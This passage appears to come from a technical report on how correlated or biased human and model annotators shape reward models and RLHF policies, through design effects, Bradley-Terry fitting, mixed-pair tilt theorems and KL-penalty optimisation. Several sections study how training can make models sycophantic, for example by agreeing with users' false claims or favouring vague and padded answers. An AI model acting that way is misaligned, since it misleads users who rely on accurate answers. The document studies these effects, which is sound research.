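Annotators' labels can also correlate because one response is plainly better. Most people will choose that response, even if they have never met and have no bias. This agreement is the information the developer is paying for, and a researcher has to separate it from the correlation that comes from annotators belonging to the same cluster.

The term "intraclass correlation" can refer to either kind of grouping. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, a 2025 analysis of people's judgements about whether tweets were sexist, reports an intraclass correlation of 92%. The labels are grouped by tweet, so the figure means that most of the variation in labels came from differences between tweets. Putting 0.92 into the design effect would wrongly imply that 200 colleagues provide about as much independent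 evidence as one person. The high figure also doesn't rule out shared leans. In the same data, annotators from Africa were much less likely to label a tweet as sexist, with an odds ratio of 0.06.

Unanimous labels could mean that the choice was easy or that every rater made the same mistake. Telling these apart takes some outside information, such as pairs with a known correct answer. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and models, keeps a probability for each explanation and updates both as new judgements arrive.

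### What is known about human annotators

Nobody appears to have measured $\rho$ among RLHF annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say so, and there seems to be no later measurement. They cite survey research in which people's answers cluster substantially, including on attitudes and sensitive topics, but their own values of 0.1 and 0.2 for $\rho$ are illustrative. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of annotation.

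Studies of rater cohesion test whether people agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) compared political and gender groups in two American datasets. One contains 2,338 YouTube comments rated for offensiveness, and the other contains a sample of 5,000 social media comments rated for toxicity. The table shows agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

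| Group | YouTube, within group | YouTube, with others | Toxicity, within group | Toxicity, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.283 | 0.258 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.185 | 0.237 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.178 | 0.292 | 0.266 |
| Men | 0.178 | 0.149 | 0.235 | 0.259 |
| Women | 0.156 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.251 |

Raters agreed with members of their own group at most about 0.03 more than with other raters, and Republicans agreed with others slightly more than with each other. The gap was sometimes larger for narrower groups. In the toxicity data, men who were political independents had an agreement score of 0.395 with each other and 0.262 with everyone else.

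These gaps are not estimates of $\rho$. They concern political and gender groups, whereas a developer needs to know about vendors and working conditions. The measure also corrects for how often people use each label, so it largely removes a group's general tendency to call comments offensive. That tendency is closer to the kind of shared bias that matters here. Still, small gaps can matter, because a $\rho$ of 0.03 would cut the effective sample size of 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 to about 143.

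Other studies measure how much individual raters differ, which bears on $\rho_{\text{self}}$. In the tutorial on learners' replies, some of the trained human raters were harsher than others. The reported variances imply that this alone would make a rater's scores for two different replies correlate at about 0.10. Annotators differed more in *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), which examines a benchmark where three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1% of all variation in the scores, while differences between models accounted for only 0.7%. Dropping one annotator changed which model came first in two of the three possible cases.

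Both figures probably overstate the problem for preference labels. An annotator who gives every response a low score can still compare two responses fairly, because the harshness cancels out. But a taste for one kind of response over another still affects the comparison.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared 60 pairs of stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length or set to a higher reasoning level. One annotator preferred that story only 37% of the time, while another favoured it in 70–80% of pairs on most aspects of psychological depth. The group preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's by 10 to 13 points, but this preference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between annotators.

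The comments suggest that the annotators disagreed because they valued different qualities, such as clarity or emotional immediacy, not because they were careless. But all seven were undergraduates in two departments at one university. With only one cluster, the study cannot show how much clusters differ, or whether students there share a taste that other readers lack. To measure $\rho$, annotators from several vendors would have to judge the same randomly assigned pairs, which a developer with a few contracts could easily arrange.

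### What is known about model judges

Researchers know much more about dependence among model judges, the language models that now supply many labels, because they can have every judge label the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven developers on four tasks. Three involve reasoning about short texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these three, with 100 human labels per item, and counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. The fourth task, RewardBench, asks the judge to choose between two responses and has known correct answers.

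Kohli averaged the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges and put this average, $\rho$, into the effective sample size formula, treating the panel as a single cluster. On MNLI, $\rho$ was 0.391, so the nine judges provided the equivalent of $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or 2.18, independent votes. The first five alone provided 1.96. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6 votes.

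A panel of nine correlated raters that labels 1,000 items still gives information about 1,000 different items, but its nine opinions on each item provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
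| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Of the four tasks, RewardBench is the closest to preference labelling, and the judges' errors were most strongly correlated on it. On three of the tasks, the panel's majority vote was less accurate than its best member, although a developer would need the correct answers to know which member that was. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the predicted accuracy, except for one unstable method, which closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation between their errors.

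Even unconnected judges would fail on some of the same items because those items are hard, but difficulty as measured by human disagreement explains only a small part of the average correlation of 0.391. Kohli grouped MNLI items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Models may find different items hard than people do, but their common errors on those items would still reflect a shared weakness. On the 319 MNLI items where all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

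Kohli also gives figures for people: 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as for the model judges. But the human figures come from drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled labels, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. Labels drawn that way can correlate only because some items are harder than others. The sampling removes any correlation between people who share a vendor or a background. The human majority also defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people share does not count as an error. The figures therefore don't show that human annotators are more independent than models, and they don't give a $\rho$ for an RLHF workforce.

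A larger panel did not help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on the same three text tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by the same kind of measure. The panel matched the spread of human opinion as closely as between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would. A third measure, of how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion were, gave between 4.2 and 6.5. These numbers are the highest but the least reassuring for a developer, because judges can deviate in many different ways and still have an average far from what people think.

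Choosing judges from different developers helps a little. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had seven models check product descriptions, each with three different prompts, making 21 judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. (Each family had only one model, so the higher figure is for the same model with different prompts.) Every judge has 2 relatives and 18 non-relatives on the panel, which gives a design effect of

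$$1 + 2\times0.53 + 18\times0.34 \approx 8.2$$

and makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 votes. Even a very large panel with one judge per family would stay below $1/0.34$, or about 2.9 votes, if new families were as correlated as these seven. In Kohli's panel, family mattered still less. Different models from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

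The panel in *SynthAVE* was nevertheless more accurate than its best member (95% against 92%), so a panel worth two or three votes can still be useful. But part of this lead may come from how Scarinci and colleagues established the correct labels. They accepted 89% of these labels without human review because the panel's majority agreed with the label the data generator had assigned. An audit of 400 such cases overturned 3%.

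Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On a benchmark split with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings provided as much evidence as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

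By another measure, a single model can be worth more than one person. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings followed the average human rating about as well as the combined ratings of two random participants did. Adding people improved the match considerably, while adding model judges helped only modestly. But because this measure uses the group's average opinion as the standard, a model that had picked up a bias shared by the whole group would score better on it.

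The study of story pairs shows how uniform model judges' preferences can be. Its human annotators chose the reasoning model's story in 55% of pairs, while the combined model judge chose it in 59 of 60. Each of the judge's five versions preferred the reasoning model's story in 87–99% of the comparisons where it had a preference. The people agreed so little that it is hard to say which stories were better. But if the judges' preference is a bias, comparing them with each other would not reveal it, because all five versions share it.

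## How does Bradley-Terry fitting turn a label shift into a reward difference?

In the running example, annotators choose the more validating of two equally good responses 53% of the time instead of 50%. A reward model represents this preference as a difference between the two responses' scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula determines the size of that difference.

### From percentages to rewards

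Suppose a share $p$ of the labels for one pair favours the validating response, and the reward model predicts a share $q$. Its average loss on the pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)\;=\;h(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The term $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ depends only on the labels, so training cannot change it. The other term is the KL divergence between the actual split and the predicted one, which is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model exactly predicts the split in the labels. Shapira and colleagues use this argument to prove that a reward model with unlimited data and flexibility reproduces every preference probability, as long as some set of rewards is consistent with all of them.

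The predicted share is $\sigma$ of the reward difference, so a perfect fit gives

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')\;=\;\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even split gives a reward difference of 0, and a 53% share gives $\log(0.53/0.47)$, or 0.12. The 3-point label shift therefore adds 0.12 to the validating response's relative reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk reach the same figure.

The same 3-point shift raises the reward difference more when one response is already the clear favourite. If its share rises from 90% to 93%, the reward difference rises from 2.20 to 2.59, an increase of 0.39. This is because the reward difference is the natural log of the odds, and going from 50% to 53% multiplies the odds by 1.13, while going from 90% to 93% multiplies them by 1.48.

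The cause in the running example could not produce that larger effect, though. It adds 15 points in a fifth of the labels, and a share of 90% can rise by only 10. Even if the affected annotators chose the favourite every time, its overall share would reach only 92%. It is more natural to assume that strain adds the same log-odds everywhere. Moving from 50% to 65% adds 0.62 to the log-odds, and the same gain takes an annotator from 90% to about 94%. The overall share then rises by less than 1 point, to 90.9%, and the reward difference rises by 0.10. One cause can therefore have nearly the same effect on the rewards of close and lopsided pairs, even though it shifts the labels much less on the lopsided ones. Anyone comparing label shifts across different kinds of prompt should convert them to log-odds first.

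If a fifth of the annotators are careless and choose at random, a response that would have won 90% of comparisons wins 82%. Its reward lead shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52, but it stays ahead. A shared bias, however, can change which response is ahead. If a plain response should beat a validating one 51:49, a 3-point shift towards the validating one makes the plain one lose 48:52. This is why Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect reward models to absorb a shared bias, although neural networks often cope well with many random label errors.

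### More labels from the same pool

With $N$ independent labels on evenly matched pairs like this one, the standard error of the fitted reward difference is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 1,000 labels the standard error is 0.06, so a 95% confidence interval around the estimated reward difference of 0.12 runs from roughly 0 to 0.24. With 100,000 labels the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.13, which all but rules out the correct value of 0.

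Sun and colleagues prove that if the true rewards are smooth enough, a neural reward model converges to them, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. In their theorem, the true rewards are the ones that generate the preference probabilities, so they include any bias the annotators share.

The Bradley-Terry loss treats the labels as independent, so correlation between annotators makes the estimate less certain than it looks. In the earlier example, 1,000 labels from five vendors carry only about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of the reward difference is then 0.29 instead of 0.06, and the 95% interval runs from about -0.45 to 0.69.

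The reward model outputs a single score, which doesn't reflect this uncertainty. If these five vendors happen to produce a 60% split, about one standard error above the expected 53%, the model learns a reward difference of 0.41. It fits that split as closely as it would fit the same split in 1,000 independent labels.

### How a bias reaches new prompts

A reward model scores new responses by the features they share with responses annotators have judged. Sun and colleagues trace this idea to a 1973 extension of Bradley-Terry, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses in each pair.

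Imagine a reward model with only two features. $V$ is 1 if the response validates the user's feelings, and $A$ is 1 if it agrees with the user's factual claim:

$$r = w_V V + w_A A$$

Suppose that in every labelled pair, one response shows both validation and agreement and the other shows neither. The annotators care only about validation, and they choose the validating response 53% of the time. The labels then determine that the weights on validation and agreement sum to 0.12, but not how that sum is divided. The loss is the same whether the full 0.12 goes to validation, goes to agreement, or is split equally between them.

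Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to its feature. The two features always occur together here, so if both weights start at zero, they receive identical adjustments and both end at 0.06. When a new user makes a false claim, a response that agrees with it then gets 0.06 more reward than one that corrects it, if neither mentions feelings. No annotator ever favoured agreement, but training attributed part of their preference for kindness to it.

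The pretrained network that the reward model starts from also affects how the 0.12 is divided between agreement and validation. Suppose the network's signal is 2 for agreement and 1 for validation. Each training step then changes the weight on agreement twice as much as the weight on validation, and the agreement weight multiplies a signal twice as large. Agreement's share is therefore four times validation's, or four fifths of the 0.12.

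Separating the features' weights requires many pairs in which only one of the features differs. With a hundred independent labels on pairs that differ only in agreement, the estimate of agreement's weight would have a standard error of 0.20, which is larger than the effect itself. Reducing the error to 0.03 would take about 4,400 labels. Real reward models use thousands of features that nobody has named, so a developer cannot collect such pairs for each one.

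A bias can also spread from one kind of prompt to another. Suppose annotators choose the validating response 65% of the time when the prompt is about distress, and half the time otherwise. If a fifth of the prompts are about distress, the overall split is again 53:47. A reward model that can distinguish these prompts can learn an extra reward of 0.62 for validating responses to them and none elsewhere. A model that can't distinguish them will learn an extra reward of about 0.12 everywhere, including on questions about tax forms, where the annotators had no preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the effects of strain will be concentrated on emotional prompts, so their test would miss a bias that has spread evenly.

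### When annotators want different things

The examples so far give the whole pool of annotators one preference probability for each pair, but that probability may combine the choices of very different people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. It shows that when there is hidden context, fitting a reward model in effect averages people's choices rather than how much they care.

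Their example is a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it benefits each low-income student by 10 units and annoys every other student by 1 unit. If 20% of students have low incomes, the average benefit is 1.2 units. But 80% of the labels favour leaving the grant out, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out.

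Averaging choices also limits how much damage a small group can do. In the running example, even if the affected fifth chose the validating response every time, the overall share would be 60% and the extra reward 0.41, no matter how strongly those annotators felt. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that the fit gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average of utilities would. They note that this can be good or bad, since the people with extreme preferences may be low-income students or people a developer would be unwise to please.

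With three or more responses, hidden differences can change the ranking in a less obvious way. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses $a$, $b$, $c$, and the other 40% rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. Then $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ by 60:40, and $b$ always beats $c$.

| Response | Share won against each rival | Average share won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 60% against $b$, 60% against $c$ | 60% | 0 |
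| $b$ | 40% against $a$, 100% against $c$ | 70% | 0.31 |
| $c$ | 40% against $a$, 0% against $b$ | 20% | -1.24 |

If developers collect the same number of labels for each pair, the reward model ranks $b$ first and predicts that it will beat $a$ 58% of the time, even though $a$ wins 60% of those comparisons. No set of three scores can match all three splits. At the best fit, the total number of wins predicted for each response equals its actual total, so a response with more wins overall gets a higher reward, even if it loses most of its comparisons with the response ranked below it.

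Ranking candidates by their average share of wins is a voting rule called the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting always ranks responses this way when all pairs appear equally often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that RLHF thereby inherits a known weakness of the rule, which can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head. The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. Without $c$ in the comparisons, the reward model would rank $a$ above $b$. (The analogy with voting has limits, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless new responses and changes as developers collect more data.)

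Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank responses by average utility if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and have the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. This doesn't protect against a shared bias, because the average utility includes that bias. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

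Giving annotators different instructions can have the same effect as using different annotators. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and an ordinary reward model has no input that distinguishes them. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each set of labels and a third on both, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. This can happen without annotator error, because some annotators were asked to judge helpfulness and the harmful answers were often more "helpful" than a refusal.

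A developer cannot detect such differences from the split on each pair. Suppose annotators divide 50:50 on every pair drawn from two validating responses and a plain one. They may all be indifferent, or half may always prefer validation and the other half the plain response. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a standard model of choice, pairwise probabilities cannot settle this kind of question, but asking people to pick the best of three can. Indifferent annotators would choose the plain response a third of the time, while divided annotators would choose it half the time. Recording who gave each label would also help, but neither step would reveal a bias that all annotators share.

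### The mixed-pair statistic

A reward model's bias towards a feature is an average over many responses. Shapira and colleagues connect this average to the labels. Take a prompt $x$, and let $y_1$ be a response with the feature and $y_0$ a response without it, both drawn from the reference policy. The reward tilt is the average difference between their rewards:

$$T(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_0)\big]$$

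A pair is mixed if only one of its responses has the feature. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that annotators prefer the response with the feature:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

Shapira and colleagues study agreement with a user's false belief, but their definitions work for any feature. Their Theorem 4 states that if Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce all the preference probabilities, $T$ is positive exactly when $B$ is positive. The proof shows that the two are equal, because a perfect fit makes each pair's reward difference equal to its log-odds, which makes the averages equal too. If all the mixed pairs in the running example split 53:47, $T$ and $B$ are both 0.12.

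This makes it tempting to count how often the feature wins and infer the sign of the tilt, but that can give the wrong answer. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses endorse a harmless misconception, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The tenth tells the user that a dangerous dose of a drug is safe, and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of the mixed comparisons, a larger share than in the running example. But the statistic is

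$$0.9\times 0.41 \;+\; 0.1\times(-4.60)\;\approx\;-0.09$$

The tilt is negative because one very lopsided loss outweighs many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how close the overall win rate is to 100%. A negative average is only partly reassuring, because nine in ten agreeing responses in this example still score above the corrections, and optimisation favours high-scoring responses.

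Theorem 5 covers reward models that fit the labels imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$T(x)\;\ge\;B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

This condition is hard to meet when the bias is small. If the probabilities range from 10% to 90%, a statistic of 0.12 guarantees a positive tilt only when the average error is below 1.1 percentage points. If they all lie between 40% and 60%, the error can be as large as 2.9 points. A model with a larger error may still have a positive tilt, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

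Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which the sign does flip. It has four responses, a mixed-pair statistic of 0.32 and a fitted tilt of -0.07. Its preferences form a cycle in which one response usually beats a second, the second usually beats a third, and the third usually beats the first. Real preferences are unlikely to look like this, but the case shows that the theorem needs some condition on the quality of the fit.

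To see how common a positive tilt is in practice, they scored responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The prompts contained a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The supportive responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the accurate responses did on the rest.

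This evidence is about reward models, not annotators. Nobody collected human labels for the same responses, so $B$ is unknown and this does not test the theorems. The two sets of instructions may also have changed the tone of the responses. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tilt could be a preference for encouraging or confident writing, and they did not control for length.

### Do reward models exaggerate what is in the labels?

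In the theory so far, a well-fitted reward model copies the annotators' bias without adding to it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that real reward models rely more than people do on five superficial features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any other traces of rewriting would appear in both. For each pair, they compared the scores of four reward models with the majority vote of three people.

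The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, a measure the researchers call miscalibration. Across the five features, how much more of the feature a response had correlated on average at -0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. When nothing else changed, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of a feature, and the reward models were moderately more likely to choose it.

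The 39.4% is hard to interpret because it counts disagreements in both directions and includes cases where the annotators themselves were unsure. Two random verdicts would disagree half the time. The annotators' agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or less if some of them voted for a tie. The actual annotators scored 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, so on many of those pairs they had hardly any shared preference for the reward models to contradict. Agreement was higher for structure (81%) and vagueness (86%).

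The researchers also looked for the source of the bias in Skywork, a public collection of preference data on which all four reward models had trained. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The reward models scored the structured rewrite higher in 89.5% of the test pairs. The researchers conclude that training turns subtle patterns in the data into exaggerated preferences.

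Part of this apparent magnification comes from counting only which response got the higher score, not by how much. A reward model that fits the running example perfectly scores the validating response 0.12 higher and predicts that it will win 53% of the time. But because that response scores higher in every evenly matched pair, it wins 100% of them by this count. The rise from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the scores could therefore occur even if the reward model exaggerated nothing. The correlation of +0.36 uses the same binary choices. A test for real magnification would compare the size of the reward differences with the log-odds in the labels, which are 0.64 for a 65.5% share.

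Counting this way cannot explain everything, because it does not turn a dislike into a liking. The five features also have quite different stories:

- **Structure.** People chose the structured rewrite about as often as the reward models did, so there is little sign of a bias that people don't share.
- **Sycophancy.** The reward models chose the sycophantic rewrite slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time.
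- **Jargon.** People chose the rewrite with more jargon in 21% of pairs and the reward models in 48%, which is closer to the 54% in the training data.
- **Length.** People chose the longer rewrite in 34% of pairs and the reward models in 60%.
- **Vagueness.** The reward models chose the vague rewrite in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did.

Jargon fits the two-feature example well. In ordinary responses, jargon may accompany expertise, so annotators who reward expertise also reward jargon without meaning to. People dislike the rewrites, which add jargon without expertise, but a reward model that has learned to credit jargon itself still gives them some reward.

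The Skywork sample does not support the same explanation for length, though it would be plausible because longer answers usually contain more and the rewrites only pad them. Its labels had about the same correlations with length and vagueness as the new annotators' labels, so they don't seem to contain the preference that the reward models show. However, the new annotators were different people from those behind the training labels, and a simple correlation could miss a preference that depends on the prompt. For these two features, it is worth looking for a cause outside the labels.

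### The pretrained base as a rival cause

A reward model starts as a language model that already has preferences of a sort. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of these preferences remains after reward training. They trained reward models from two bases, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, on the same labels with the same settings. They then had the reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

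The Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. Before reward training, the language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words. Both kinds of reward model learned from the same labels, so annotator bias cannot explain the difference.

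Preference data reduced the gap but did not always close it. With the roughly 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, the gap became small after around 100,000 comparisons, but a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that point. More labels therefore weaken the base model's influence, but they entrench any bias the annotators share.

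These findings are directly relevant to the four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which all started from Gemma or Llama. The two smaller ones belong to the GRM family, whose training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities. Christian and colleagues found a large gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based GRM models even after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Most of those comparisons came from sources other than Skywork, so a sample of Skywork labels may also not represent the GRM models' training data well.

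Still, a difference over "love" and "freedom" is not evidence that pretraining causes a preference for padding or vagueness. Single-word answers to grand questions are also unlike most preference data, so the pretrained model may have more influence on how they are scored. For a more direct check, researchers could use the same rewritten pairs and measure the probability each pretrained model assigns to the vague and specific versions before any preference training, then track the reward difference as they add labels. If the preference for vague answers is present at the start and shrinks with training, the annotators are probably not its source.

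## When does policy optimisation enlarge the bias?

In the running example, the fitted reward model gives a validating response 0.12 more reward than an equally good plain one, which reproduces the annotators' 53:47 split. The policy trained on this reward may validate users about as often as the reference policy does, or it may do so nearly every time. This depends mostly on how strongly the developer optimises and how much responses differ in other ways that earn reward.

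### From a reward difference to a change in the odds

For each prompt, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by an exponential of the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. To check that no other policy does better, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the training objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective becomes

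$$\lambda\log Z(x)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it costs nothing only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\;e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

A reward difference of $\Delta r$ therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this rule to calculate how a shift in the labels changes the policy. In the running example $\Delta r$ is $\log(0.53/0.47)$, so the multiplier is $(0.53/0.47)^{1/\lambda}$. If the reference policy writes validating and plain responses equally often, $\lambda=1$ gives a 53:47 split, the same as the annotators'. With $\lambda=0.1$ the multiplier is 3.3 and the split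 is about 77:23. With $\lambda=0.05$ the multiplier is 11 and the split is about 92:8.

These values of $\lambda$ are within the usual range, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put at 0.01 to 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO, which have the same optimal policy. They calculate that if 80% of people prefer one of two responses, a policy trained with $\lambda=0.1$ writes the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

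### How much optimisation do these figures assume?

The multiplier looks less dramatic once we work out how far the policy has to move to reach it. Real responses differ in accuracy, clarity and much else besides validation. Suppose that, validation aside, the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and that validating responses have the same distribution shifted up by 0.12. The multiplier $e^{0.12/\lambda}$ then applies to validating responses as a group. Weighting a normal distribution by $e^{r/\lambda}$ moves its mean up by $s^2/\lambda$ and leaves its spread unchanged, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is

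$$K=\frac{s^2}{2\lambda^2}$$

$K$ is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. With $s=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the divergence is 50 nats and the average reward rises by 10 standard deviations. The reference policy would write a response with a reward that high about once in $10^{23}$ attempts.

As a familiar comparison, the conventional formula for the divergence of best-of-N is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which gives about 1.8 nats for best-of-16. The table shows the optimal policy at several strengths, again with $s=1$ and an evenly split reference policy.

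| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average reward | Validating : plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 53:47 |
| 0.52 | 1.8 (as in best-of-16) | 1.9 | 56:44 |
| 0.29 | 5.9 (as in best-of-1,000) | 3.4 | 60:40 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 77:23 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 20 | 92:8 |

At the divergence of best-of-16, the bias has grown from 3 points to 6, which is still far from 77:23.

The rises in reward are the largest possible at each divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that when rewards are normally distributed, a policy within $K$ nats of the reference policy can raise the average by at most $s\sqrt{2K}$. Combining this with the odds rule gives the multiplier at a fixed divergence:

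$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta r}{s}\sqrt{2K}\right)$$

How much optimisation enlarges the bias therefore depends on the size of the bias relative to the other variation in reward. At the divergence of best-of-16, the split would be 61:39 if $s$ were 0.5, but would stay at 53:47 if $s$ were 2.

A standard deviation of 1 is a reasonable guess. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it implies that two annotators judging the same random pair disagree about 36% of the time, close to the 37% that Slocum and colleagues cite for HH-RLHF. This is rough evidence at best, because the responses in that dataset may vary more or less than those of a particular reference policy.

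Developers also have to state $\lambda$ together with the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward while keeping $\lambda$ fixed doubles the reward term in the exponent. The 77:23 figure assumes that the rewards are in log-odds, without any rescaling after the Bradley-Terry fit, and that the policy has reached the optimum.

The KL penalty alone would allow a much more biased split than 56:44. A policy that wrote only validating responses, and otherwise matched the reference policy, would have a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The optimal policy stays near 56:44 because writing only validating responses would raise average reward by only 0.06, while choosing better responses of every kind raises it by about 1.2 for the same divergence. This assumes that training can raise the probability of any good response separately. In a real network, it may be easier for training to instil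 one habit that fits every prompt, such as opening with sympathy, than to improve accuracy. The bias could then grow faster than it does in the table.

### What real training runs do

The KL divergence of a reinforcement learning run is hard to compare with the table. A run could plausibly report 50 nats, which is only 0.25 nats per token over a 200-token response. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning improves the reward less per nat than best-of-N does, so much of the movement away from the reference policy does not increase the reward. The paper concluded that KL divergence is an unreliable measure of optimisation when comparing methods.

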